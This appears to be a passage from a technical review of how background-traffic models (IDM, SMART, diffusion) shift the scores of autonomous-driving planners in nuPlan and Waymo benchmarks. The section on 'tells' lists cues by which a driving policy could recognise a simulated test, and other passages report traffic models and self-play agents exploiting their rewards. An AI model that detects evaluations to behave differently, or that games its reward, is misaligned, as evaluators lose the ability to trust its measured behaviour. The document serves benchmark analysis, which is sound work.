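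They ran 13 planners and the recorded human in both kinds of traffic, using the trained networks that each planner's developers had published. Two of the planners follow rules, six learned by imitation, and four are hybrids that combine a network with rules. The last, CaRL, learned by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error in simulation. The average changes from IDM to SMART were:

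| Type of planner | Number | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 2 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Hybrid | 4 | −3.3 | −4.8 |
| Imitation | 6 | −5.2 | −2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (CaRL) | 1 | −3 | −3 |

The general drop in scores is the best-supported result. Scores fell in 23 of the 26 comparisons, stayed level in two and rose in one. The recorded human's score also fell, from 80 to 76 on Val14 and from 69 to 64 on Test14-hard. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic inflates planners' scores because IDM cars leave large gaps and yield early. Consistent with this, the learned planners lost most on time to collision, progress, comfort and at-fault collisions. Components that have little to do with other drivers, such as keeping to the speed limit and staying on the road, changed much less.

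They also conclude that imitation-trained planners suffer in easy scenes and rule-based planners in hard ones, because fixed rules cannot express how to negotiate for a gap. The evidence for this is thin. The rule-based average covers two planners, and only one fits the conclusion. The planner that itself uses IDM lost nothing on Val14 and 7 points on Test14-hard, while PDM-Closed lost 4 points on Val14 and only 2 on Test14-hard. In a set of 280 scenes, the average drops by about two points if six scenes go from full marks to zero.

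Switching from IDM to SMART changed the order of the planners surprisingly little, given the abstract's claim of biased rankings. With scores rounded to whole points, only one pair swapped places on Val14, both near the bottom, and two pairs swapped on Test14-hard. The switch mainly lowered everyone's scores, whereas switching from replay to IDM had turned an 8-point lead into a 13-point deficit.

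CaRL scored highest when SMART controlled the other cars, with 90 on Val14, one point ahead of PDM-Closed, and 82 on Test14-hard, eight points ahead. Hagedorn and colleagues credit its training, in which it experienced the consequences of its own actions. That is plausible, but SMART traffic explains little of the lead, since CaRL was already nine points ahead on Test14-hard when IDM controlled the other cars. Test14-hard is made up of PDM-Closed's worst scenes.

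Some scores fell less, or even rose, in scenes where several lanes interact, such as lane changes and turns at intersections. SMART cars, unlike IDM cars, take account of vehicles in the next lane. When an IDM planner drives among IDM cars, neither the planner nor the traffic does this, and switching the traffic to SMART raised the planner's score by up to 12% in such scenes. A low score in a merging test with IDM traffic may therefore result from the traffic rather than the planner.

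### Crowded lane changes

Hagedorn and colleagues also tried 30 lane-change scenes from interPlan, a benchmark that makes nuPlan scenes harder by editing them. The planner has to change lanes to follow its route, in light, medium or heavy traffic, with ten scenes each. Six of the planners show the range of results, with the IDM score first and the SMART score second:

| Planner | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
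|---|---|---|---|
| IDM planner | 63 → 59 | 62 → 58 | 63 → 53 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| PlanTF | 50 → 34 | 41 → 37 | 74 → 42 |
| PlanCNN (imitation) | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |

Hagedorn and colleagues interpret the results as showing that rule-based planners get worse gradually, while learned ones collapse at some point. PlanCNN certainly collapses in heavy traffic, where it scores zero in all ten scenes. CaRL's loss of 37 points is also striking, and they link it to CaRL's training among IDM cars.

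But each cell has only ten scenes, and the figures are erratic. PlanTF and CaRL both did best in the heaviest traffic when IDM controlled the other cars, for no obvious reason. Diffusion Planner did better among SMART cars than among IDM cars in both medium and heavy traffic.

The rule-based planners' steady scores also have a simple explanation. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that PDM-Closed does not change lanes. Its score of 62 with IDM traffic is roughly what a planner gets here for staying in its lane and ignoring the task. That would often be the safe choice on a real road, so the score isn't absurd, but it doesn't measure how well rule-based planners handle a contested merge.

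SMART may also be unreliable in these scenes, because it was trained on ordinary traffic and they contain added cars. Hagedorn and colleagues describe its cars as still realistic in dense traffic, but they measured realism only on ordinary recorded scenes. When a planner and a SMART car collide in dense traffic, either one could be behaving oddly.

### A second learned background, with opposite results

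A month later, Peng and colleagues published a similar experiment with a different learned traffic model. It is a diffusion model, which produces a path by starting from noise and removing the noise step by step. They also replaced nuPlan's IDM cars and tested on Test14-hard.

The two studies found opposite changes in score for the recorded human and PlanTF. The recorded human's score fell from 69 to 64 with SMART but rose from 69 to 86 with the diffusion model. PlanTF's score fell from 59 to 58 with SMART and rose from 60 to 73 with the diffusion model. PDM-Closed lost points in both studies, 2 with SMART and 8 with the diffusion model. It finished 16 points ahead of PlanTF in SMART traffic but 6 points behind it in diffusion traffic.

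Peng and colleagues infer that rule-based planners had been benefiting from IDM's simple behaviour, and that their own benchmark evaluates learned planners more fairly. Hagedorn and colleagues found that, on the same scenes, PDM-Closed still beats every planner that learned purely by imitation. Each team presents its own traffic as more realistic than IDM and recommends it as a new standard.

The conflict must come from the learned traffic, not from some other difference in set-up. Where both teams used IDM traffic, their scores agree to within about a point for every driver they both tested except UrbanDriver, for which they may have used different versions.

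The table compares the results of both studies with those from plain replay. The replay scores for Diffusion Planner and PDM-Hybrid come from Distelzweig and colleagues, and the rest come from Vasudevan and colleagues. PDM-Hybrid is a version of PDM-Closed with a learned correction to the later part of its plan.

| Driver | Replay | Diffusion traffic, Peng and colleagues | IDM, Peng and colleagues | IDM, Hagedorn and colleagues | SMART, Hagedorn and colleagues |
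|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 86 | 86 | 69 | 69 | 64 |
| PDM-Closed | 65 | 67 | 75 | 76 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 66 | 67 | 76 | 76 | 72 |
| IDM planner | 56 | 57 | 62 | 62 | 55 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76 | 76 | 69 | 68 | 63 |
| PlanTF | 73 | 73 | 60 | 59 | 58 |
| UrbanDriver | 52 | 56 | 49 | 41 | 38 |
| GC-PGP (imitation) | 43 | 46 | 43 | 43 | 41 |

The first two columns are nearly the same. For the nine drivers Peng and colleagues tested, scores in diffusion traffic differ from replay scores by 1.7 points on average, and from IDM scores by 7.7. The biggest difference from replay is 4.2 points, for UrbanDriver. So the difference between the two learned backgrounds looks very much like the older one between replay and IDM.

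### Which cars react

The method in *nuPlan-R* suggests why. Only some of the background cars react. At each step the simulator gives every surrounding vehicle $i$ an interaction score,

$$I_i = w_d\, e^{-d_i/d_0} + w_v \frac{|v_i|}{\max |v|} + w_h\left(1 - |\cos \Delta\theta_i|\right),$$

where $d_i$ is its distance from the tested car, $v_i$ its velocity relative to the tested car and $\Delta\theta_i$ the difference in heading. The constants $w_d$, $w_v$ and $w_h$ are weights, and $d_0$ sets how quickly distance counts against a vehicle. The learned model moves the $k$ vehicles with the highest scores, and all the others replay the log. Peng and colleagues do this to save computation and to keep the simulated traffic from drifting away from real traffic. They don't state $k$.

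If $k$ is small, most of the traffic is log replay. The formula may also select the wrong cars. A car that follows the tested car in the same lane at the same speed scores zero on the second and third terms, so its total depends only on how close it is. An oncoming car on the far side of the road can get the maximum score for relative speed. Depending on the weights, the following car could stay on replay and cause the usual false alarms.

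The cars that do react may also stay close to the log. The diffusion model takes both past movements and goal positions as input. If those goals come from the recording, a "reactive" car adjusts its path but still heads for the place where it ended up in the log.

When the tested car drives just as the human did, realistic traffic should mostly behave as it did in the log, so a good traffic model should give the recorded human a high score. The 86 could therefore be a sign of quality, and SMART's 64 a warning. However, plain replay also gives the human 86, so a high score for the human can't distinguish realistic traffic from traffic that doesn't react.

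The result of 64 does not prove that SMART is unrealistic either. The recorded human follows a fixed path, which fits only what the other drivers did in the recording. Even with a perfect model of drivers, a car would sometimes go somewhere it didn't go in the recording, and the recorded human would drive into it.

Peng and colleagues offer evidence that their traffic is realistic. It matched the recordings more closely than IDM did in its range of manoeuvres and in how near cars came to a collision. It also did slightly better than the diffusion model it builds on, which they attribute to the selection of cars and some smoothing of the paths. But replayed cars match the recording by definition, so leaving many of them in the scene improves these results however the learned cars behave.

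The most likely explanation is that most of the traffic was replayed, since this accounts for all nine scores, including PDM-Closed's fall, but it is still an inference. Raising $k$ until every vehicle reacts would test it directly, by showing whether the scores move away from the replay column. Neither team reports such a run, or a run with both learned models in the same software.

### Points for staying close to the log

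Part of the drop with SMART may come from the scoring. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, July 2026) shows how a score can reward closeness to the log whatever the traffic does. The researchers, from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, built a planner that weighs safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency in that order. They ran it and the recorded human driver through 150 scenes of Waymo data with IDM traffic, and checked both against 25 rules of their own.

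Two of the 25 rules compare the car with the recorded driver in the log. One counts a violation whenever the car is more than 2.4 metres from where the recorded driver was at that moment. The other allows 4 metres, and about 23 degrees of difference in heading. The recorded driver scores 100 on both by definition, however badly they drove.

On these two rules, the new planner scored 10.1 points below the human. On sixteen rules about safety and traffic law, the average difference was 0.04 points. Two other planners showed the same pattern. A version of PDM-Closed scored 32.1 points below the human on the two log rules and 2.2 below on the sixteen others. A simple car-following controller scored 67.0 below on the log rules and 1.9 below on the others. If all 25 rules count equally, the new planner did worse than the human in 44 scenes and better in 32. On the sixteen rules alone, it did worse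 in 30 and better in 34.

The planner has some real faults that don't show in the average of 0.04. It did 2 to 3 points worse at staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit, but made up for it by keeping a better following distance. Still, the main finding is hard to dispute, because the way the two rules work means that a planner that picks a different but equally good gap will lose points in any traffic.

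nuPlan's closed-loop score has a term that is coupled to the log by Hajieghrary and colleagues' own definition, although they say it has none. They call a rule coupled to the log if the same driving would get a different score with a different log. nuPlan measures progress as a share of the recorded human's progress, so the same 75 metres of driving earns full marks if the human covered 75 metres and half marks if the human covered 150.

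This matters when the background cars behave differently from the recorded ones. Suppose the recorded driver covered 150 metres, but the tested car gets stuck behind a simulated car that drives at half the recorded speed. If the tested car covers 75 metres and does everything else perfectly, it scores 84. If the simulated car stops and the tested car waits behind it, covering less than 30 metres in total, it scores zero. In one scene that Hagedorn and colleagues illustrate, a SMART car turns right and stops at the side of the road. CaRL steered around it, but a planner that waited would have lost points for a delay that the recorded driver never faced.

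Distelzweig and colleagues' component scores for SPDM fit this account. On Test14-hard, SPDM was about as safe among SMART cars as among IDM cars, with collision scores of 97.8 and 97.2 respectively and identical time-to-collision scores. Its progress score was lower among SMART cars, at 71.9 compared with 78.0, and the share of scenes in which it managed at least 20% of the human's progress was 88.2% compared with 94.9%. Most of the drop in its overall score, from 80.8 to 75.0, must therefore come from progress. SPDM may have been too timid among SMART cars, or the SMART cars may have been slower than the recorded ones, and the score is the same in both cases.

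Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest that coupling to the log explains part of the shifts in both benchmarks. That seems right for SMART, but the better imitators gained points in diffusion traffic, so coupling would have to have the opposite effect there. Traffic that stays near the log would make the recorded driver's progress easier to match.

### One planner in all three kinds of traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues tested a new planner, BIBeR, in replay, IDM and SMART traffic. BIBeR relies on other drivers' reactions. For example, it may merge because it predicts that the car behind will brake. It starts with a set of possible paths for itself, taken from SPDM, and a set for each nearby vehicle. It then goes through the vehicles several times, updating how likely each one's paths are based on what the others will probably do.

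The same planner can score lower or higher in replay than in reactive traffic, depending on how much the scenes require it to deal with other road users. On Test14-hard it scored 73.0 in replay, 79.6 with IDM and 75.7 with SMART. Replay was the hardest setting there, as one would expect for such a planner when the car behind never brakes. On Val14 replay was the easiest setting, with a score of 90.1, compared with 89.8 with IDM and 87.4 with SMART.

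The comparison with SPDM is more informative, because SPDM chooses among the same kinds of paths but assumes that nobody reacts. In the 30 lane-change scenes with IDM traffic, SPDM led by 84.1 to 81.2. With SMART traffic, BIBeR led by 70.0 to 63.4, and it passed the time-to-collision check in 26 scenes against SPDM's 20. A team that tested only with IDM would conclude that reasoning about reactions doesn't help, which makes sense when the other cars ignore an attempted merge. With only 30 scenes, though, a different outcome in two or three of them could erase BIBeR's lead, and on Val14 SPDM stayed slightly ahead even in SMART traffic.

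Distelzweig and colleagues also adapted the planner to the simulator. Their neural network predicts IDM cars poorly, so for replay and IDM they added a filter that first discards paths that would hit another road user, assuming others keep a constant velocity. On Test14-hard the filter raised the score by 7.3 points in replay, 3.4 with IDM and 0.5 with SMART. On Val14 it raised the score by two or three points in all three, which surprised them. So part of the gain comes from better driving and part from a better fit to one kind of simulated traffic.

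This study isn't an independent check on SMART. It shares an author with the earlier one and uses the same SMART cars, and its SMART scores for older planners nearly all match the earlier results.

### Simulations compared with simulations

None of these six studies compares its scores with how the planners drove on real roads. Hagedorn and colleagues state that all their experiments rest on the premise that SMART reproduces real traffic better than IDM does. They support this by showing that SMART cars have an average error of 0.75 metres from the recorded paths over eight seconds, against 9.6 metres for IDM cars. Replay would have an error of zero on that measure. The measure can show that SMART imitates drivers well, but not which simulator scores planners most accurately.

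Comparing the planners on real roads would be awkward. As Dauner and colleagues point out, planners in nuPlan receive an exact map and the true position of every object, and a real car has neither. Perception errors would affect the results, as would the behaviour of other drivers. But the disagreement between the simulated results is large enough that a rough comparison might settle it. On Test14-hard, PlanTF scores 6 to 8 points above PDM-Closed in replay and diffusion traffic, and 13 to 17 points below it in IDM and SMART traffic.

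## Learned traffic models and how well they react

The two learned traffic models led to opposite conclusions about the same planners, so it matters how such models work and how well they react to a car they don't control. The models learn from the same recordings that replay uses. Those recordings show many drivers merging, yielding and hesitating in response to other people, but the software under test may do things that few people do.

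### How SMART moves a car

Many later models build on *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the network that Hagedorn and colleagues put in place of IDM. Its method comes from language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. In SMART, a token is half a second of movement.

Wu and colleagues cut recorded trajectories into half-second pieces, grouped similar pieces, and used one typical piece from each group as a token in the model's vocabulary. One token might mean going straight on at 10 m/s, and another braking gently in a left turn. They also cut the map into pieces of up to five metres and gave these pieces their own tokens.

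Wu and colleagues then rewrote each recorded drive as a sequence of tokens. No token fits the recording exactly, so a car that follows one ends up slightly off its real position. They started the next token from this slightly wrong position and chose the one that ended closest to the real path, so that each token made up for the error of the one before.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, learns to predict these sequences. For each agent it takes in the agent's own past tokens, the nearby pieces of road, and the movements of other agents within 50 metres. It returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For agent $i$, training minimises

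$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta\left(a_i^{t+1} \mid a^{1:t}, r\right),$$

where $a_i^{t+1}$ is the token that the recorded agent used next, $a^{1:t}$ stands for the movements so far and $r$ for the road. This loss falls as the network gives a higher probability to what the recorded driver did.

In a closed-loop test, the traffic then moves in a cycle:

1. The network reads the current scene, including the tested car's actual position.
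2. It computes the probability of each token for each background agent.
3. The simulator picks one token per agent, either at random according to the probabilities or by taking the likeliest.
4. The agents carry out their tokens for half a second, while the tested car follows its own software.
5. The new movements join the history, and the cycle starts again.

One step takes less than 10 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for simulation in real time.

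SMART bases its reaction to a car that cuts in on recorded driving, not on a braking rule. When the tested car cuts in, the scene becomes more like recorded scenes in which the driver behind braked, so the braking tokens become more likely. How well the agents react therefore depends on whether the recordings contain enough similar scenes. The agents also choose their tokens at the same time, so two cars at a crossing may both set off, and the conflict affects their choices only half a second later.

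### What later methods change

SMART learns by continuing real recordings, but in a simulation it has to continue its own output. A small error puts a car in a slightly unusual position, where the next prediction is slightly worse, and after a few seconds the car may have left the road. Wu and colleagues counter this by sometimes replacing a token with a similar but incorrect one during training, so that the network learns to correct such errors.

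CAT-K, short for "closest among top K", is a method of fine-tuning, which means giving an already trained model extra training. As Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues explain in *RLFTSim* (2026), the model generates several plausible next moves, and training continues from the one closest to the recorded path. The model therefore trains on situations that its own mistakes produce, while staying close enough to the recording for it to remain a useful guide.

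That works well against drift, but it does little to improve how the model reacts to other cars. The recorded path remains the target, so the model learns to steer a car back to where it was in the log, which is wrong if the tested car is now there.

Another improvement, TrajTok, changes the vocabulary itself. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that TrajTok's tokens cover the possible movements better and more symmetrically.

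Diffusion models address the problem of cars choosing their paths separately. VBD, a leading example, first predicts a goal for each agent, then generates paths towards those goals for all agents at once. This makes the paths fit together, so two cars are less likely to move into the same gap. These paths usually include one for the tested car. If the tested car does something else, the other cars' paths no longer fit its movements until the model generates new ones.

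*AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) addresses missing context in driving logs. When a driver slows down for a blind corner, a log of boxes and positions records the slowing but not the corner. *AutoWorld* therefore supplies its diffusion model with predictions made from raw lidar scans. In the nuPlan scenes with the most hidden road users, this model's collision rate was 15%, compared with 58% for a similar model that used only trajectories.

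Reinforcement learning trains a traffic model on scores for whole simulations, instead of the token-by-token scores used in ordinary imitation. Ahmadi and colleagues fine-tuned SMART with a realism score as the reward. They ran several simulations of a scene, scored them as a group, and rewarded each simulation according to how much the group's score would drop without it.

A model can also satisfy a reward in unwanted ways. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a traffic model that engineers can steer towards, say, safer or slower driving. Steering an early version towards lower speeds brought 76% of the agents to a standstill.

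Self-play requires little recorded human driving. Copies of one policy control all the cars and learn by trial and error. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which an agent gains a point for reaching its destination and loses one for colliding or leaving the road. The agents drove for the equivalent of about 63 years. Self-play should help with the shortage of unusual situations in recordings, because half-trained copies of the policy create many such situations.

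Agents trained by self-play can settle on conventions that work among themselves but not with people. With a reward this simple, an agent might learn to reach its destination in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. The earlier GIGAFLOW project used nine separately tuned reward terms to get natural driving. Cornelisse and colleagues instead trained a small imitation model on 30 minutes of human driving and penalised the policy for departing from that model.

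The researchers then put one self-play car among replayed human traffic. It caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes when trained without the human data and in 0.7% when trained with it. SMART with CAT-K fine-tuning, trained on 52 days of human driving, caused a collision in 1.6%. This is reasonable evidence that self-play agents can cope with cars outside their control, although the other cars drove exactly as a human had.

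Self-play can also produce different types of driver. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes traffic agents with aggressive and cautious settings. The aggressive ones tend to drive faster and overtake more, but in some scenes agents don't behave according to their setting.

### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores realism

Developers usually compare these models on a benchmark that Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, each model receives a map and one second of recorded movement, and must produce 32 different versions of the next eight seconds for cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

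Each recording shows only one of the many possible futures, so there is no set of real futures to compare with the 32 simulated ones. The challenge measures how likely the model made the recorded future. For each feature, such as a car's speed, it sorts all the simulated values into bins and calculates the share that fell into the same bin as the recorded value. If the recorded car kept to 10 m/s and 60% of its simulated speeds fell into the bin containing 10 m/s, the car's speed score is 0.6.

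Ahmadi and colleagues write the complete score as

$$\sum_d w_d \left[\prod_{(a,t)} \hat{P}_{d,a}\left(k^*_{d,a,t}\right)\right]^{1/|V|}.$$

Here $d$ is a feature with weight $w_d$. The recorded value for agent $a$ at time $t$ falls in bin $k^*_{d,a,t}$, and $\hat{P}_{d,a}$ is the share of simulated values in that bin. The bracket is the geometric mean over all $|V|$ pairs of agent and time.

Four of the ten features describe motion: speed, acceleration, angular speed and angular acceleration. Three describe interaction: collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision. The other three are leaving the road, distance to the road's edge, and running a red light, a feature Waymo added in 2025.

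Waymo's *Challenges* page says that the company held no formal competition in 2026 but kept the leaderboards open. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues list the following scores:

| Model | Approach | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld | diffusion with lidar | 0.7865 |
| DecompGAIL | reinforcement learning | 0.7864 |
| SMART-R1 | reinforcement learning on SMART | 0.7858 |
| RLFTSim | reinforcement learning on SMART | 0.7857 |
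| TrajTok | next token, new vocabulary | 0.7852 |
| CAT-K | closed-loop fine-tuning of SMART | 0.7846 |
| SMART | next token | 0.7814 |

A newer model, which *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) builds from a small language model, scores 0.7833.

The top six models score within 0.002 of one another. Ahmadi and colleagues put the standard error of such a score at about 0.0003, so the order of the first two is not meaningful. Model size also has little effect on the score. On the 2024 version of the benchmark, a SMART model with 101 million parameters scored 0.7614, and one with 7 million scored 0.7591.

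The models' scores are also close to the maximum, which is below 1 because a recorded car that speeds up passes through several bins, and even a perfect copy has only part of its values in each. Lu and colleagues list 0.833 for the recorded driving scored against itself, though that figure predates the 2025 change to the formula. Ahmadi and colleagues suspect the scores have levelled off partly because the measure is inadequate, and not because simulated traffic can't get any better.

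Cornelisse gives good reasons to agree in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. Collisions and off-road events make up half of the score, and the recordings contain false examples of both. In 5,000 random scenes, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% an off-road event. The collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, since the dataset shows ordinary driving. A perfect copy of the human driving with all these events removed scored only 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

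Ahmadi and colleagues found something similar in training. When they rewarded SMART only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, its realism score fell from 0.7804 to 0.7786. So a traffic model can score lower on realism because it drives more safely than people do according to the labels.

### Why a high score doesn't require reactions

A more basic problem for testing is that the entrant's model also drives the tested car. Waymo wants whole scenes to be realistic, so it scores the tested car, like every other agent, on how well it imitates the recording. The background agents therefore never encounter software that drives differently from the people in the training data.

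Waymo's challenge requires entrants to keep the tested car and the traffic in separate components. Neither may have access to the other's next move, so that the traffic component could in principle work with new driving software, but the challenge never tests this. Zhang and colleagues object that a model that controls all road users can coordinate the tested car with the others to avoid collisions. The separation limits this to some extent, but both components usually learn from the same recordings, so each can predict the other well.

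Cornelisse calculated the highest possible score, 0.82, from 32 copies of the recorded movements on a set of scenes without false collisions. Those copies are a log replay, so traffic that reacts to nothing would win the challenge if entrants had access to the recordings used for scoring.

The score also ignores timing, which matters a great deal for reactions, because it pools the values from all eight seconds. Suppose the tested car brakes at four seconds and the car behind it brakes at five. If the simulated car behind brakes at two seconds instead, for no reason, it can have the same speeds and accelerations over the whole scene and score the same on them. Only the features that involve other agents, such as the distance to the nearest object, might show the difference.

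*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds that the challenge scores only some agents, mainly those with long recorded tracks, so a car that behaves strangely may not be scored.

Other measures deal with reactions more directly. *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving* (2026) measures how long a driver takes to change speed in response to another car, and how close the two cars are to a collision before and after the change. These measures are much nearer to what a safety test needs, although the main evaluation covers a single intersection.

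### ReactSim-Bench

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a benchmark that tests how traffic models react to a car they don't control. The tested car follows a path that differs from the log, while the model moves all other road users.

To find suitable paths, the researchers ran Diffusion Planner, an imitation-trained planner, 16 times in each of many nuPlan scenes. They removed its route information and increased its randomness to get more varied paths. Filters discarded paths that stayed too close to the log, left the road, were physically impossible, affected nobody, or ran into stationary or slow vehicles. People then checked the remaining paths and chose one per scene, keeping only conflicts that the other drivers could reasonably avoid.

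This produced 2,636 scenes of eight seconds each. In 937 of them the tested car follows roughly its recorded path but at a different speed, in 900 it shifts sideways, for example by changing lanes, and in 799 it goes in another direction. With replayed traffic, another road user collides with the tested car in 83% of the scenes, and in 98% the time to collision drops below half a second.

The main measure is how many background agents per scene hit the tested car and are at fault. Zhang and colleagues apply much the same fault rules as NAVSIM, but to the background agents instead of the tested car. For comparison, they also let each model drive the tested car, as in Waymo's challenge.

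| Traffic | At-fault collisions per scene, deviating tested car | The same, model drives the tested car | Agents per scene within 0.5 s of hitting the deviating car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.98 | – | 1.54 |
| CTG (early diffusion model) | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| VBD | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| MTR (motion predictor) | 0.146 | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| CAT-K | 0.143 | 0.010 | 0.40 |
| SMART | 0.142 | 0.013 | 0.40 |
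| TrajTok | 0.141 | 0.010 | 0.42 |

The learned models do react. The best avoid about 86% of the collisions that replay produces, and the weakest, CTG, avoids more than a third.

But these models react much less well than the comparison in the third column suggests. When an outside controller drives the tested car, the collision count rises 11-fold for SMART, 14-fold for TrajTok and 15-fold for CAT-K. Part of this rise is due to the test, because Zhang and colleagues chose paths that cause conflicts, and human drivers would probably have more collisions in these scenes too. The paper gives no figure for human drivers, so we can't tell how much of the 0.14 is due to the models. The tested car also sticks to its path whatever happens, whereas real driving software would usually brake too.

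However, the test may overstate how well the traffic models react, because the deviating paths come from a planner that learned to imitate people. The models could react worse to software that drives less like a person.

More realistic traffic models do not necessarily react better. MTR, which was designed to predict motion rather than simulate traffic, strays further from the recorded paths than CTG, at 2.5 metres on average against 1.9, yet it causes less than a quarter as many collisions with the deviating car. CAT-K fine-tuning makes SMART more realistic without improving its reactions. Zhang and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model's reactions as slightly worse, but the difference of about two collisions in 2,636 scenes is negligible.

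In one of their examples, the tested car joins a main road from a ramp earlier than in the log, and the car behind needs to make room. With CTG, that car barely leaves its recorded path and hits the tested car. With CAT-K, it slows down, but not enough. It brakes in time only with TrajTok. In another scene, the tested car turns off in an unexpected direction, and a car controlled by VBD roughly keeps to its recorded path and hits it.

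Pourkeshavarz and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind, in which separate planners drove the tested car among AutoWorld's traffic. With a rule-based planner, the background agents spent 12.7% of the time off the road, about twice as much as when AutoWorld also controlled the tested car. The agents may sometimes steer off the road to avoid a collision, but most drivers would avoid it another way.

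### How often the model reads the scene

A traffic model can predict several seconds of motion at once instead of making a new prediction at every step. This saves computation, but the agents cannot respond to anything the tested car does until the model makes its next prediction.

In the earlier braking example, the car behind loses 9 metres of its 20-metre gap for each second of delay, so the cars collide if the total delay exceeds about 2.2 seconds. Suppose a traffic model has learned a typical human delay of one second. If it takes in new data every half second, the total delay is at most 1.5 seconds, and the cars stay at least 6.5 metres apart. If it takes in new data every two seconds, the total delay can reach three seconds, and the cars may collide, depending on when the braking starts between updates.

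Zhang and colleagues tried different intervals between readings of the scene and found that models generally react better when they read it more than once per second. The effect varies between models because each new prediction also adds a small error. They used half-second intervals for their main results.

A traffic model can score worse on Waymo's benchmark if it updates its predictions often. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models got higher realism scores when they made a new prediction less often than once every two seconds. When the model controls every road user, nothing unexpected happens between predictions, so fewer predictions mean fewer errors. Waymo requires more frequent updates than that, but a team tuning its model for the challenge still has a reason to update as rarely as the rules permit, which would make the traffic worse for testing.

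### Tells that remain in reactive traffic

A tell is an observable feature that is more likely in a test than on the road. The most obvious tell of replay, a car behind that never brakes, largely disappears once the traffic reacts. Several other tells remain, and a policy could in principle detect them, though it is unclear how many observations it would need.

In nuPlan's reactive mode, pedestrians and cyclists still follow the log. If the tested car stops at a crosswalk where the recorded driver kept going, the pedestrian at the kerb keeps waiting. If the car arrives earlier than the recorded driver did and keeps moving, a pedestrian may walk into its side. SMART and the other entrants in Waymo's challenge can also control pedestrians and cyclists, but if a simulator uses such a model only for cars, a driving policy could still recognise the test from pedestrians and cyclists who don't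 react.

Cars controlled by SMART can change what they are doing only every half second, which is every fifth step in a simulator with ten steps per second, and they all do so at the same moment. This shared timing would be a stronger sign of a simulation than the delay alone, which would be a weak sign because real drivers also react late. Real drivers don't all change what they are doing at the same instant.

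**Impossible movements.** Zhang and colleagues count how often a vehicle speeds up or slows down at more than 6 m/s². This happens in 0.16% of steps with replayed traffic, 3% with TrajTok, and about 10% with SMART and CAT-K. The most likely cause is a jump in speed where one token ends and the next begins. It happens in only 0.01% of steps with VBD, so the fault is avoidable.

Hagedorn and colleagues always used SMART's most probable token, which is the most likely next move for each simulated driver. If nine out of ten drivers would yield in some situation, all of the simulated drivers yield. This also makes the test too easy, because it leaves out the dangerous driver who would not yield.

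Always taking the most likely token can also make a car wait too long. Suppose a stationary driver has a 30% chance of setting off in any given half second. A real driver would have a 76% chance of leaving within two seconds. But "stay" is the more likely token at each step, so the simulated car never moves unless the chance of setting off rises enough as it waits. Choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities would remove this clue that the traffic is simulated, but two runs of the same test could then differ.

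**Odd reactions to unfamiliar driving.** Simulated cars brake too little for an early merge, keep to their recorded path or leave the road more often than real cars do. These reactions mostly appear when the tested car does something unusual, so a policy would cause them by driving differently from the recorded humans and would seldom encounter them otherwise.

Waymo's challenge leaves out road users who arrive after the simulation starts. This hardly matters over eight seconds, but *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* reports that over 31 seconds, traffic thins out in models that add no new agents. The thinner traffic inflates these models' scores because there are fewer cars to collide with.

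### Passing for human on video

One way to judge simulated traffic is a driving Turing test, in which people watch videos and try to tell human driving from simulated driving. Log replay would pass perfectly, because real drivers made every movement in it. But viewers see only what each car did on one occasion, not what it would have done if another car had braked.

The tested car can check whether other traffic reacts to it, because it takes part in the scene. It can slow down and detect whether the car behind does too, or edge into a gap and detect whether anyone makes room. Its driving policy also has other advantages over a person watching a video. An object-level simulator gives it exact positions ten times per second, and it may have trained on years of simulated driving. People watching a screen can easily miss a jump in speed at every fifth step, but the jump would be obvious in the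 position data.

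## How policies come to depend on the traffic they train in

A planner's score can change with the background traffic in the test even if the planner never trained in a simulator. So to find out whether a policy depends on its training traffic, researchers have to vary that traffic and keep the test the same.

### Trained in one kind of traffic, tested in another

In 2023, Fu and colleagues ran this experiment in Waymax. They trained one policy among replayed cars and another among IDM cars, then tested each in both kinds of traffic. The policies learned by trial and error. They lost a point for each step in which they overlapped with another road user and a point for each step off the road, and gained nothing for making progress. The figures are averages over three training runs:

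| Trained among | Tested among | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with the car off the road | Progress relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed cars | Replayed cars | 8.7% | 5.2% | 194% |
| Replayed cars | IDM cars | 4.9% | 4.3% | 215% |
| IDM cars | Replayed cars | 25.2% | 4.9% | 163% |
| IDM cars | IDM cars | 6.5% | 3.7% | 178% |

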